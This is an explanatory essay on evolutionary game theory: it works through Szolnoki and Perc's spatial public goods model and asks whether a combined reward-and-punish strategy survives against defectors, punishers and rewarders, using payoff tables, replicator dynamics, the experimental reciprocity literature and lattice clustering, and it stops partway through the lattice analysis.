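# Can a strategy that both rewards and punishes survive? The spatial public goods game and populations of AI agents

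## The question and the ideas it rests on

Members of a group that depends on voluntary contributions can encourage them by rewarding those who give or punishing those who don't. Either way, the member who rewards or punishes gives something up. Researchers use evolutionary game theory, the study of how behaviours spread or die out according to how much they benefit those who adopt them, to find out which of these behaviours can last.

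Five households share a well, and each is supposed to put money into its upkeep. One puts in nothing. A second pays its share, gives a gift to every neighbour who has paid, and takes the trouble to fine the one who has not. A third pays its share and helps with the fining but gives no gifts. The remaining two pay their shares but neither give gifts nor fine anyone. If households copy the neighbours who end up best off, can the habit of both rewarding and fining survive when other households do only one of these, or neither?

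In *Correlation of positive and negative reciprocity fails to confer an evolutionary advantage*, Szolnoki and Perc (2013) used a computer model to test whether a strategy that both rewards and punishes can survive. They found that it survives only under narrow conditions. Their model is a version of the public goods game, which economists use in laboratory experiments and theorists use on paper.

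### The public goods game

Each of five players has one unit of money and either puts it into a common pot or keeps it. The organiser of the game multiplies the pot by a number r, the synergy factor, and divides the result equally among all five players, whether they contributed or not.

Let r be 3. If everyone contributes, the pot of 5 grows to 15, each player receives 3, and each is 2 units better off. If one player keeps their unit, the pot of 4 grows to 12 and each share is 2.4. The four contributors are then 1.4 units better off, and the player who held back is 2.4 units better off. Whatever the others do, a contributed unit returns only three fifths of a unit to the person who gave it, so holding back always gains 0.4. If all five players reason this way, nobody contributes and nobody gains anything, though each could have gained 2 units. The same conflict between individual and group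 interest arises whenever r is greater than 1 and smaller than the number of players.

A player who contributes nothing is a defector. To change the defector's calculation, the other players need some way to react. Suppose that a fine costs 0.1 to impose and takes 0.5 from the defector, and that a reward costs 0.1 to give and brings a contributor 0.5. The group at the well now has four kinds of player. One player is the defector, and another follows the combined strategy of contributing, fining defectors and rewarding other contributors. A third is a punisher, who contributes and fines but does not reward. The other two are plain cooperators, who only contribute.

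| Player | Share of the pot, less own contribution | Fines or rewards received | Price of fines and rewards given | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cooperator (each of two) | 1.4 | +0.5 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Punisher | 1.4 | +0.5 | −0.1 | 1.8 |
| Defector | 2.4 | −1.0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Combined strategy | 1.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 1.0 |

The incentives make defection a losing choice, since the defector ends with 1.4 and would have had 2.5 by contributing. But the player who did most to bring this about finishes last, behind even the defector. The plain cooperators finish first because they receive the rewards and benefit from the fines without paying for either.

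Players like these are second-order free riders. They contribute to the pot, which is the first-order duty, but leave others to pay for enforcing that duty. In their review of the field, *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017) report that researchers widely count second-order free riders among the biggest obstacles to stable reward and punishment. Rewards and fines are themselves a kind of public good, so anyone tempted not to contribute to the pot has the same reason not to pay for them.

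The punisher in the well example is a less obvious free rider. It pays its share of the cost of fining, but it also receives half a unit in rewards and never rewards anyone in return. A rewarder, who contributes and rewards but never fines, likewise benefits from other people's fines. Szolnoki and Perc deliberately left out plain cooperators, who neither reward nor fine, to keep second-order free riding from deciding the contest. But their model still includes players who do one job and avoid the other, and these are the combined strategy's closest rivals.

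### Copying and survival

In an evolutionary model, each player holds a strategy, plays, and collects a payoff. From time to time, a player compares payoffs with another and may copy the other's strategy. The better the other has done, the more likely the player is to copy it. Strategies that earn higher payoffs therefore tend to spread, without any player having to work out in advance which is best. In Szolnoki and Perc's version, a player occasionally copies someone who is doing worse, which represents mistakes and misjudgements.

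A strategy survives if part of the population still uses it in the long run, even if that part is only a tenth of the players and the rest are defectors and punishers. A strategy that takes over most of the population for a while and then disappears has not survived.

Finding out which strategies survive requires following the whole population, because copying changes which strategies each player meets. The table above shows only one group at one moment. The combined strategy earns the least there, so it seems that it should lose followers fastest. But if plain cooperators replace both the punisher and the combined player, the fines stop, and the defector again earns 2.4 while everyone else earns 1.4. Plain cooperators then lose followers too. A strategy that does badly against one rival can last if a second rival keeps the first from spreading, and it can fail even where it does good work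 if others get the benefits.

### Three meanings of "mixing" reward and punishment

A population can mix reward and punishment by containing some players who only punish and others who only reward. If both types last, they coexist. A single player can also do both whenever the occasion arises, giving up some of its own payoff each time, and this is called the combined strategy. The types can coexist whether or not the combined strategy survives. Punishers and rewarders might live side by side in a population where nobody does both, and players who do both might persist after the last pure rewarder has gone.

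Game theory textbooks use "mixed strategy" differently, to mean that a player randomises. For example, a player might toss a coin each round, giving rewards on heads and imposing fines on tails. Over many rounds this player bears about half the cost of each activity, while a player with the combined strategy bears the full cost of both. A population of identical coin-tossers looks much like an even split of punishers and rewarders, but copying can't shift its balance between reward and punishment because everyone already has the same strategy. In the split population, punishers can gain followers at the rewarders' expense.

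Physicists add to the confusion by using "mixed phase" for a state in which several strategies survive together, as Szolnoki and Perc do. Each player in their model holds one strategy until it adopts another, rather than choosing at random among several. The questions are which strategies coexist and whether the combined strategy is among them.

### One disposition or two?

Interest in a strategy that both rewards and punishes came from a theory about human cooperation. In the early 2000s, a group of economists and anthropologists argued that such cooperation rests on "strong reciprocity". Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, explain the term as a willingness to repay gifts and to punish breaches of cooperation and fairness norms, even in anonymous, one-off encounters between people who are not kin. These conditions matter because they exclude the usual selfish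 motives for rewarding or punishing, such as building a reputation, expecting a return, or helping relatives.

In *Strong reciprocity, human cooperation, and the enforcement of social norms*, Fehr, Fischbacher and Gächter (2002) described one "behavioral propensity" to cooperate when treated fairly and to punish those who do not cooperate. They also showed that this propensity can produce almost universal cooperation where purely selfish players would let cooperation collapse. On this view, rewarding and punishing both come from a single taste for fairness.

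Much of the support came from the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder, who can accept or reject the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who turns down a low but positive offer therefore gives up money to make the proposer lose more. Proposers seem to expect this. Perc and colleagues report that the most common offer is half the money, whereas the most common gift in the dictator game, where the recipient has no say, is nothing. The threat of rejection clearly raises offers, but it is harder to say why people reject them, and the theory of strong reciprocity requires the motive to be the same one that makes people generous.

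In *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity*, Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2012) tested this link. If one preference for fairness lies behind both kinds of conduct, people who reject unfair offers should also behave well when generosity is called for. Participants played the ultimatum game and three others. In the dictator game, they could give money away. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, who receives a larger sum and decides how much to send back.

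Rejecting unfair offers did not correlate with prosocial behaviour in any of the other three games. The trust game is the most informative of these because sending money back directly repays a kindness, which is positive reciprocity. Even there, people who punished unfairness were no more inclined to repay. Participants' answers to questions after the experiment suggested another motive for rejection. Responders may reject a low offer because accepting it would mean accepting a lower standing than the proposer's. A person can care about their own standing without caring much about treating others fairly.

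Failing to find a correlation is weaker evidence than finding one, because a single choice in a game is a noisy measure of character, and noise can hide real connections, especially in small laboratory samples. Egloff, Richter and Schmukle (2013) replied to the study by analysing a much larger body of data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey of private households. According to Szolnoki and Perc, this analysis showed that positive and negative reciprocity vary independently.

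*Success and Prevalence of Homo Reciprocans* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2006) describes how the panel measured these traits. In the 2005 wave, about 21,000 people rated how well a set of statements described them, some about returning favours and some about paying back injuries. A sample that large is unlikely to miss a sizeable link by chance. However, the survey recorded what people said about themselves, whereas the experiments recorded what they did with money. Because the two methods are so different, their agreement is better evidence than either gives alone.

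Defenders of strong reciprocity can reply to this criticism, and their best evidence predates it. Fehr, Fischbacher and Gächter had shown that people also punish someone who treated a third person unfairly, or who defected against a third person in a prisoner's dilemma. A bystander has received no insulting offer and has no inferior status to refuse, so concern for one's own status cannot fully explain punishment. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (2023) also attributes rejection in the ultimatum game to preferences about what other people get, such as a wish to see bad behaviour punished, rather than to anger that overrides judgement. Both findings support the idea that punishers care about fairness, but they don't restore the link between punishing and rewarding, since a person may want wrongdoers punished without feeling much urge to reward anyone.

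Later studies have mostly found the same separation. In *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016) had adults who had shown their altruism by donating a kidney play the ultimatum game. The donors punished unfair offers no more often than the comparison group. However, people who rated themselves as more altruistic on a questionnaire did punish more. Their scores may reflect how they wish to appear more than how altruistic they are, since donors and non-donors scored alike and earlier research had linked the questionnaire to reputation among peers but not to conduct.

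In *The Structure of Human Prosociality*, Böckler, Tusche and Singer (2016) gave 329 people 14 tasks and measures, from money games to questionnaires, and looked for groups of responses that rose and fell together. They found four: altruistic behaviour, behaviour driven by norms, strategic behaviour, and what people reported about themselves. If helping and norm enforcement came from one disposition, the altruistic and norm-driven responses should have formed one group.

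By 2016 the view that positive and negative reciprocity are separate was almost standard. *The Development of Theory of Mind and Positive and Negative Reciprocity*, a study of preschool children, opens by citing behavioural experiments, panel data and evolutionary game theory as evidence that the two are distinct and often uncorrelated. Evolutionary game theory does not really belong on that list, because its models can show which strategies would succeed under given rules but contain no observations of people.

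Szolnoki and Perc used their model for a more modest purpose. If a strategy that both rewards and punishes had a clear evolutionary advantage, the human data would be puzzling, because selection should have linked the two habits. The data are easier to understand if the strategy has no such advantage. Even so, the model fits the data less closely than it seems to. Two traits can be uncorrelated while many people have both. If 60 per cent of a population punish, 60 per cent reward, and the traits are independent, 36 per cent do both. A population in which the combined strategy had died out, leaving separate punishers and rewarders, would show a negative correlation, since nobody who punished would ever reward. The experiments and the survey found that the traits were independent, which is consistent with many people doing both.

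## What each strategy earns, and why doing both loses in a well-mixed population

In Szolnoki and Perc's model, each group has five players, and each player is a defector (D), a punisher (P), a rewarder (R) or someone who both punishes and rewards (B). Every P and B fines each defector in the group β/4 and pays γ/4 per fine. Every R and B gives each of the other contributors β/4 and pays γ/4 per reward. Since a player has four companions, β is the most anyone can lose to fines or gain from rewards in one group, and γ is the most anyone can spend on fining and rewarding others.

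Szolnoki and Perc used the same β and γ for fines and rewards so that neither punishing nor rewarding would start with an advantage. If a fine took away more than a reward of the same cost gave, punishers would have a larger effect for what they spent.

A player's payoff depends on its four companions. Let d, p, q and b be the fractions of these companions who are defectors, punishers, rewarders and combined players, so that 1 − d is the fraction who contribute. The payoff is the sum of the first two columns below, minus the third.

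| Strategy | Share of the pot, less own contribution | Fines or rewards received | Price of fines and rewards given |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | (4r/5)(1 − d) | −β(p + b) | 0 |
| P | (4r/5)(1 − d) + r/5 − 1 | +β(q + b) | γd |
| R | (4r/5)(1 − d) + r/5 − 1 | +β(q + b) | γ(1 − d) |
| B | (4r/5)(1 − d) + r/5 − 1 | +β(q + b) | γ |

The −1 in the last three rows is the player's contribution. The preprint of Szolnoki and Perc's paper omits it from the payoff formulas, although the rules in the text require contributors to make it. Without the −1, contributing would raise a player's payoff by r/5 whatever the others did, so there would be no dilemma. A review by Perc and colleagues, including Szolnoki, gives the same four formulas with the 1 subtracted.

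With the 1 restored, contributing lowers a player's payoff by 1 − r/5, before any fines or rewards. In a well-mixed population without incentives, everybody ends up defecting when r is below 5, the group size, and contributing when r is above 5.

### Four strategies in the same seat

Let r = 2.5, β = 0.55 and γ = 0.1, and suppose that a group of five already has two defectors, one punisher and one combined player, leaving one place open.

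A defector who takes the seat shares a pot of 2 that has grown to 5, and so receives 1. The punisher and the combined player each fine the defector 0.1375, which leaves 0.725. A contributor who takes the seat raises the pot to 3, which grows to 7.5. The contributor's share is 1.5, or 0.5 after subtracting the contribution, and the combined player adds a reward of 0.1375. This leaves 0.6375 before the contributor spends anything on fines or rewards. A punisher pays 0.05 to fine two defectors and keeps 0.5875. A rewarder pays 0.05 to reward two contributors and also keeps 0.5875. A combined player does both, pays 0.1 and keeps 0.5375.

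The order of the three contributors does not depend on these particular numbers. With the same companions, they contribute the same amount and receive the same rewards, so their earnings differ only by what they spend on punishing and rewarding. If d is the share of defectors among the companions, the punisher (P) spends γd and the rewarder (R) spends γ(1 − d). The combined player (B) spends both amounts, which add up to γ because every companion is either a defector to fine or a contributor to reward. P therefore earns γ(1 − d) more than B, and R earns γd more than B.

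These gaps don't depend on r or β. Stronger rewards don't help B against P, because B's rewards go to other players and B receives no more rewards than a punisher in its place would. P and B earn the same only when all four other players in the group are defectors, and R and B earn the same only when none of them is. Hilbe and Sigmund's *Incentives and opportunism* (2011) notes the same relation in a two-player game, where doing both is "weakly dominated" by punishing alone, meaning that it never earns more and sometimes earns less.

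Against defectors, however, a combined player is the most useful companion a contributor can have. In any given seat, P's payoff minus D's is

β(p + q + 2b) − (1 − r/5) − γd.

A punisher among the companions makes defecting less attractive by fining defectors, and a rewarder makes contributing more attractive by rewarding contributors. A combined player does both, so it has the effect of one punisher plus one rewarder. All contributors share that benefit, but the combined player alone gives up payoff to provide its fines and rewards.

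### From payoffs to shares

In a well-mixed population, groups form at random and everyone faces the same average company. The fractions d, p, q and b can then stand for shares of the whole population, and the formulas in the table give each strategy's average payoff. To find out how the shares change, theorists use the replicator equation. For punishers it reads

dp/dt = p × (average payoff of punishers − average payoff of the population),

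and each of the other strategies has an equation of the same form. A strategy that earns more than the average grows, at a rate proportional to its advantage, and one that earns less shrinks. A strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, because nobody is left to copy.

Biologists first used the replicator equation to describe reproduction, but it also describes copying. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) gives an elementary derivation. Two players, drawn at random, compare what they earned in their latest games. The first adopts the second's strategy only if the second earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference. A player may have earned more just because of who else was in the game, but because the probability is proportional to the difference, this luck averages out in a very large population. The strategies then spread or shrink according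 to their average payoffs, as in the replicator equation. The derivation holds for games in groups as well as in pairs.

Under this equation, the ratio of punishers to combined players, p/b, grows at a rate equal to the difference between their payoffs, γ(1 − d), so B loses ground to P as long as any contributors remain. The ratio of rewarders to combined players, q/b, grows at the rate γd. B therefore loses ground faster to P when defectors are rare and faster to R when they are common. The two rates add up to γ, so the product of the two ratios grows exponentially at the rate γ, however many defectors there are. Since p and q can't exceed 1, b must shrink towards zero, over the long run at least as fast as exp(−γt/2). This happens for any r and β, provided that both P and R are present at the start and γ is above zero.

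P alone is enough to remove B. Without R, either contributors persist and P keeps growing relative to B, or contributors die out and B dies out with them. R alone is not always enough, because once defectors are gone, R and B behave identically and earn the same.

Szolnoki and Perc's players copy each other by the Fermi rule, which makes the chance of copying an S-shaped function of the payoff gap. This differs slightly from the copying Fontanari describes. Fontanari shows that a curved rule of this kind does not lead exactly to the replicator equation, so it can change how fast the population evolves and shift its equilibria. In a well-mixed population, any rule under which a higher payoff attracts more copying still favours P over B, because P earns at least as much as B whichever players they are grouped with.

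Different costs for fines and rewards would not help the combined player either. If fining costs up to γ₁ and rewarding up to γ₂, the punisher's advantage over the combined player becomes γ₂(1 − d), which is what the combined player spends on rewards.

### Strong against defectors, weak against punishers

The table below gives a single player's payoff from each of the four strategies when everyone else in the population plays the same strategy. The parameters are again r = 2.5, β = 0.55 and γ = 0.1.

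| The player is | All others D | All others P | All others R | All others B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 1.45 | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| P | −0.60 | 1.50 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| R | −0.50 | 1.40 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| B | −0.60 | 1.40 | 1.95 | 1.95 |

In a population of combined players, a lone defector earns 1.45 while everyone else earns 1.95, so defection can't begin to spread. In a population of punishers, a defector earns only 0.05 less than the punishers do, and in a population of rewarders, it earns 0.05 more than the rewarders do. If combined players competed only against defectors, they would take over from any starting share above 55 per cent. Punishers would need more than 92 per cent, and rewarders would lose from any starting share.

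Yet players who only punish (P) can invade a population of players who both punish and reward (B), because they receive rewards without giving any and so earn 2.05 to B's 1.95. As P spreads, fewer players give rewards, and once everyone plays P, each player earns only 1.50. Everyone is then worse off than when all played B, but P still spreads because it earns more than B at every stage.

Two of the four uniform populations are stable. A population can resist small groups of newcomers if its strategy is the single best reply to itself, a basic result covered in the survey *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003). In the table, D and P meet this condition. In a population of D, D earns 0 and any other strategy would lose money. In a population of P, P earns 1.50 and any other strategy would earn less. D is stable whenever r is below 5, and P is stable when β is greater than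 1 − r/5, so that the largest possible fine exceeds the net cost of contributing. When both conditions hold, the outcome is bistable, meaning that the starting shares determine which of the two states the population reaches.

When all four strategies start with equal shares, punishers earn the most, at 1.25, followed by defectors at 1.225, rewarders at 1.20 and combined players at 1.175. Defectors increase because they earn more than the average contributor. Combined players decrease fastest, although they count twice in holding defection back because they both reward and punish. The punishers' lead over defectors depends on these combined players, whom they outcompete. By the time the combined players' share has fallen from 25 per cent to about 20 per cent, defectors earn more than punishers too, and defection then spreads to the whole population.

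### Can defectors, punishers and rewarders balance?

With B gone, the specialists might still coexist with defectors. Their shares can stay constant, at a "rest point", only if all the strategies present earn the same. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that if no rest point includes every strategy, the population always moves towards a state in which at least one is missing. The theorem applies here because each strategy's payoff in a mixed population is a weighted average of its payoffs in uniform populations.

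P and R earn the same when their bills are equal, γd = γ(1 − d), which happens only when exactly half the population defects. With more defectors, punishing is the more expensive job and R gains on P. With fewer, rewarding is the more expensive job and P gains on R. Defectors must also earn as much as the other two. At d = 1/2 and b = 0, the gap between P and D is β/2 − (1 − r/5) − γ/2, and setting it to zero gives

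β = 2(1 − r/5) + γ.

The three strategies have a common rest point only at one exact value of β. In the example that value is 1.1, twice the 0.55 assumed so far, and at r = 4.5 with the same γ it would be 0.3. When β has the required value, there is a whole line of rest points, because it makes no difference how the contributing half divides into punishers and rewarders when fines and rewards are equally strong.

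The three strategies can coexist in equilibrium without such exact values if fines and rewards differ in size. Suppose a fine can take up to f and a reward can give up to h, both at cost γ. An equilibrium then exists whenever one of f and h is above 2(1 − r/5) + γ and the other is below it. The mix of punishers and rewarders adjusts so that the average strength of their incentives equals this value. With f = 1.3 and h = 0.9, for example, half the population defects, a quarter punishes and a quarter rewards. Unequal costs change the share of defectors instead. If fining costs 0.3 and rewarding costs 0.1, P and R earn the same when a quarter of the population defects, because each then spends 0.075.

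A population would not stay at any of these rest points. One of them is half defectors, a quarter punishers and a quarter rewarders. Suppose chance reduces the defectors to 40 per cent and raises the other two groups to 30 per cent each. More people then fine defectors and reward contributors, so punishers earn 0.12 more than defectors and rewarders 0.10 more, and the defectors' share falls further. If chance instead raises the defectors to 60 per cent, punishers and rewarders earn less than defectors by the same margins, and the defectors' share rises further.

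The standard test for stability gives the same answer in general. It calculates two growth rates for small disturbances in the share of contributors and the proportion of punishers among them. At a stable rest point, these rates must have a negative sum. With equal prices, the sum is (1 − r/5 + γs)/2, where s is the proportion of punishers among contributors. This is positive for every r below 5, so the rest point is unstable whether fines or rewards are stronger. Unequal prices don't change the sign. On the line of rest points that appears when fines and rewards are equal, a change in the mix of punishers and rewarders neither grows nor shrinks, but a change in the share of defectors still grows.

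So neither the combined strategy nor a steady mixture of defectors and the two specialists lasts in a well-mixed population, because incentives become more effective as more people supply them. This feedback pushes the population towards one extreme or the other.

### Letting plain cooperators in

So far every contributor has had to reward, punish or do both. In *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) analysed a well-mixed population of defectors, punishers, rewarders and plain cooperators (C), who do neither. They left out the combined strategy. The players meet in pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma, but the comparison between the three kinds of cooperator works the same way. A punisher earns what a plain cooperator earns, minus the price of a fine times the share of defectors. A rewarder earns the plain cooperator's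 payoff minus the price of a reward times the share of cooperators of all kinds.

P therefore earns as much as C only when there are no defectors, and R earns as much as C only when everyone is a defector. These conditions can't both hold, so there is no rest point where all four strategies coexist, however large the fines and rewards are. The same payoff differences hold in the public goods game, where a plain cooperator also earns γ more than B, whatever the mix of strategies.

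Nguyen and colleagues then added an institution, an outside body that pays or charges some strategies but does not compete with them. It can make the four strategies balance only if its payments meet an exact condition. Compared with plain cooperators, punishers must receive an extra fraction of the price of imposing a fine, and rewarders an extra fraction of the price of giving a reward, and the two fractions must add up to exactly 1. If the institution pays half of each price, P, R and C earn the same when half the population defects. The fines and rewards must also be strong enough that defectors earn no more than the rest at that point. When they are, there is again a line of rest points, along which more punishers make up for fewer rewarders. In the cases Nguyen and colleagues plotted where the institution paid or charged only punishers and rewarders, a population of defectors remained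 stable.

Plain cooperators also make a population of punishers unstable. When there are no defectors to fine, C and P earn the same, so their shares drift at random. In the example, defectors can invade once fewer than 91 per cent of contributors punish. That threshold is the net cost of contributing (0.5) divided by the fine (0.55). By leaving out plain cooperators, Szolnoki and Perc therefore protect punishers from their most harmful rival, but B still loses to P.

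Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001), in *Reward and Punishment in Minigames*, had already described this kind of drift. They studied punishment and reward in separate games, so no player could do both. In each game, two players each decide whether to give the other a gift that costs the giver c and is worth more than c to the recipient. A player can then pay to fine a partner who gave nothing (in the punishment game) or to return something to a partner who gave (in the reward game). Unlike in Szolnoki and Perc's model, giving and reacting are separate traits, so a player who never gives may still punish or reward.

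In the punishment game, a population in which everyone gives can contain any mixture of punishers and non-punishers, since nobody has to pay to fine anyone. It resists defection as long as the share of punishers is above c divided by the fine, the same ratio that gives 91 per cent in the public goods game. With a gift that costs 1 and a fine of 2, the threshold is one half. Small random changes eventually push the share of punishers below that threshold. Non-givers who don't punish then spread until nobody gives or punishes.

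In the reward game, the drift happens at the other extreme, when nobody gives. Players willing to reward lose nothing then, because there are no gifts to reward, so they can become common by chance. If enough of them accumulate, giving earns more than not giving, and it spreads. But rewarding those gifts reduces the rewarders' earnings. Players who give without rewarding overtake those who do both, and players who do neither then overtake the players who only give. The population returns to almost no gifts.

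Punishing doesn't reduce a player's payoff when everybody cooperates, and rewarding doesn't reduce it when nobody does. A player who does both always gives up at least γ in total, because when there is almost nobody to punish there are many to reward, and vice versa.

Sigmund and colleagues found that reputation can change these outcomes. Players sometimes know whether their partner punishes, and some who would normally give hold back from a partner known not to punish. Non-punishers then lose gifts, so punishers earn more than non-punishers even when everybody normally gives. A population that gives and punishes becomes stable however small the chance of being found out, although the population without gifts also remains stable. For reputation to help rewarders, some players who normally give nothing must give to partners known to reward. This destabilizes the state without gifts, but the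 population doesn't settle. It cycles among the four types, and random shocks keep disturbing the cycle. They concluded that reputation is essential to both reward and punishment, and works considerably better with punishment.

The argument against B assumes that a player in a given position is treated the same whether or not it rewards and punishes. Reputation works by breaking that assumption. Szolnoki and Perc's players have no reputations, but they do have fixed neighbours. Because neighbours copy one another's strategies, a player that both rewards and punishes may be surrounded by different strategies than a player that only punishes.

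## How the game runs on a lattice, and what clustering changes

In Szolnoki and Perc's model, each player has a fixed place on a large square grid, or lattice. The edges join up, with the last player in each row next to the first and the top row next to the bottom one, so every player has exactly four neighbours.

### Five groups for every player

A player and its four neighbours form a group of five. Each neighbour is also at the centre of its own group, so every player belongs to five groups. It plays the same strategy in all five, and its payoff is the total from those games.

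A player has four companions in each of its five groups, but only 12 different players fill these 20 places. It meets each of its four neighbours in two groups, each of the four players diagonally next to it in two, and each of the four players two squares away in a straight line in one. It can copy only its neighbours, but its earnings also depend on the other eight players.

Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, found that such indirect links make differently shaped lattices behave alike. When players on a square or honeycomb lattice met only in pairs, cooperators survived most easily if they and the other players made a moderate number of mistakes in choosing whom to copy. In larger groups, fewer mistakes always helped cooperators, whichever lattice they were on.

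That is some reason to trust results from a square lattice, but only for networks where everyone has about the same number of contacts. A few people with very many contacts can greatly change the outcome. The review *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013) describes a model of such a network in which each cooperator splits a fixed contribution among its groups. Relative to group size, cooperators in this model need less than half the synergy factor that they need on a lattice.

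### How a strategy passes to a neighbour

At the start, the computer gives each player one of the four strategies at random, with equal chances. It then repeats one small operation. It picks a random player x and adds up x's payoff from its five groups. It picks one of x's four neighbours, y, and does the same. Then x passes its strategy to y with the probability

w = 1 / (1 + exp[(Π_y − Π_x)/K]),

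where Π_x and Π_y are the two payoffs and K sets how often players make mistakes. This is the Fermi rule, which takes its name from a formula in physics with the same shape. Szolnoki and Perc set K to 0.5.

Suppose x has earned 4 and y has earned 3. The exponent is (3 − 4)/0.5 = −2, and exp(−2) is about 0.135, so x succeeds with probability 1/1.135, or 88 per cent. If the payoffs were swapped, x would still succeed 12 per cent of the time. With equal payoffs, the chance is one half. If K were close to zero, only the higher earner could pass on its strategy, and if K were very large, payoffs would hardly matter.

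Small savings matter because payoffs add up over five games. A player who saves 0.1 in every group is 0.5 ahead in total, enough to win 73 per cent of the time.

The value 0.5 is a compromise. Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc (2011) explain in *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* that it gives results typical of a population that makes few mistakes, while letting the simulation settle reasonably fast. The computer updates one player at a time. Perc and colleagues warn that updating all players at once could produce spurious results, especially when mistakes are rare.

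A "Monte Carlo step" consists of as many repetitions of this operation as there are players, so each player has on average one chance per step to pass on its strategy. Since players only copy, a strategy that has died out can't return. A population with only one strategy left can never change again, and physicists call this an absorbing state.

### Why the simulations had to be so large

Szolnoki and Perc used lattices of 400 to 7,200 sites a side, or 160,000 to almost 52 million players. They ran each simulation for 10,000 to 100,000 Monte Carlo steps before measuring each strategy's share.

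One reason to use a large lattice is that a strategy can die out by chance on a small one. When three strategies form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, their numbers rise and fall, and on a small lattice one of them can fall to zero. One of the other two then takes over, although all three would have lasted in a larger population.

Some combinations of strategies also take longer to form than others, which can be a problem. Four strategies allow 15 possible sets of survivors, from one strategy alone to all four together. Some of these sets can resist invasion only after their members have formed a particular pattern on the lattice. If the computer scatters the strategies at random, a simpler combination may take over the whole lattice before that pattern has room or time to develop.

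Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc studied a game with defectors, plain cooperators and "pool punishers", who pay a fixed fee into a fund for fining defectors. On a lattice of 390 sites a side, a random start left only pool punishers within 1,000 steps. When the game started from large blocks of each strategy, all three survived in a cycle. When the researchers put the two outcomes side by side on one lattice, the cycle took over the pool punishers' territory. To reach the cycle from a random start, they needed a lattice more than 1,500 sites a side.

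In *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games*, Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó (2011) added a fourth strategy, punishers who fine defectors individually, which made random starts even less reliable. At one setting, even on lattices of 5,000 sites a side, most random starts ended with only defectors or only pool punishers, and very few reached the three-strategy cycle. To test whether the cycle was the stable outcome, they let it develop on a smaller lattice and then replaced half the population with individual punishers. The cycle spread back over the sites it had lost. At some settings, a random start could miss the most stable outcome even at 7,200 sites a side.

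For this reason Szolnoki and Perc also used prepared starting states. The general method is to divide the lattice into blocks, put different sets of strategies in them and forbid copying between blocks until each has settled into its typical pattern. The simulation then allows copying between blocks, and the pattern that spreads into the other's area is the more stable one.

The results therefore describe very large populations, in which every pattern has a chance to form. A village of 200 people might well reach a different outcome. A random start is also hardly realistic because, as Perc and colleagues point out, movements and initiatives in human societies nearly always begin locally, among people who already think alike.

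### Why clusters help cooperators

Without fines or rewards, contributors on the lattice survive whenever r is above 3.74, compared with a threshold of 5 in a well-mixed population. Players copy their neighbours, so contributors tend to live next to other contributors and benefit from their contributions. Researchers call this effect network reciprocity, although players in the model don't deliberately return favours. Nowak and May described it in 1992 for the prisoner's dilemma on a grid.

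A lattice can also help defectors, who survive there until r reaches 5.49. A few scattered defectors, each surrounded by contributors, can do very well. How much network reciprocity matters among people is uncertain, since large experiments had found no evidence for it by the time Szolnoki and Perc published their model.

The effect of clustering is easy to calculate for two neighbours, one a contributor and the other a defector. Let n_C be the number of the contributor's 20 companion places that other contributors fill, and let n_D be the same number for the defector. Without fines or rewards, the contributor receives (r/5)(n_C + 5) from the pots and pays in 5, while the defector receives (r/5)n_D. The contributor's lead is therefore

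r − 5 + (r/5)(n_C − n_D).

The first part, r − 5, is the contributor's lead over the defector in a well-mixed population, where both can expect the same number of contributors among their co-players. The lattice adds the second part, which helps the contributor if it has more contributors among its co-players than the defector does.

When a straight border separates a region filled with contributors from one filled with defectors, a contributor at the border meets other contributors in 13 of its 20 places, and the defector opposite meets them in only 7. The contributor then earns 2.2r − 5 more than the defector, which puts it ahead when r is above about 2.27. A contributor alone among defectors meets no other contributors, while the defector next to it meets it twice. The lone contributor earns less than that defector unless r is above 8.33.

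### What fines and rewards add at the border

The same counting works for punishers, rewarders and players who use the combined strategy. This illustration comes from the payoff rules and compares two players at a single moment rather than following the whole population.

Suppose everyone on the contributing side is a punisher. The defector at the border meets punishers 7 times and loses β/4 each time, or 1.75β in total. The punisher opposite meets defectors 7 times and pays 1.75γ in total to fine them. Fines therefore add 1.75(β − γ) to the punisher's lead over the defector.

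If everyone on that side is a rewarder, the defector loses nothing. But the rewarder at the border has fellow rewarders in 13 places. It receives 3.25β from them and gives up 3.25γ to reward them, so its lead grows by 3.25(β − γ).

A player with the combined strategy receives 3.25β in rewards and loses 5γ for the rewards and fines it gives, while the defector loses 1.75β in fines. The combined player's lead over the defector therefore grows by 5(β − γ), which is the punisher's gain plus the rewarder's. The gains add up for any shape of border because fines and rewards enter the payoffs separately.

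With r = 2.5, β = 0.55 and γ = 0.1, a plain cooperator at a straight border would be 0.50 ahead of the defector opposite. A punisher would be 1.29 ahead, a rewarder 1.96 and a combined player 2.75. In a well-mixed population, a player gets the same rewards whether or not it gives any, but on the lattice, combined players are next to each other and get back much of what they give.

### Why a straight border is too kind to contributors

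If borders on the lattice stayed straight, unaided cooperators would gain ground whenever r was above 2.27. Because the borders don't stay straight in the simulations, these cooperators die out unless r is above 3.74.

Unless r is above 8.33, any irregularity in the border between contributors and defectors helps the defectors at first. If a contributor converts the defector opposite, the new contributor sticks out into a row of defectors and earns less than the defectors on either side of it. If a defector converts a contributor instead, the new defector sticks out into a row of contributors and earns more than they do.

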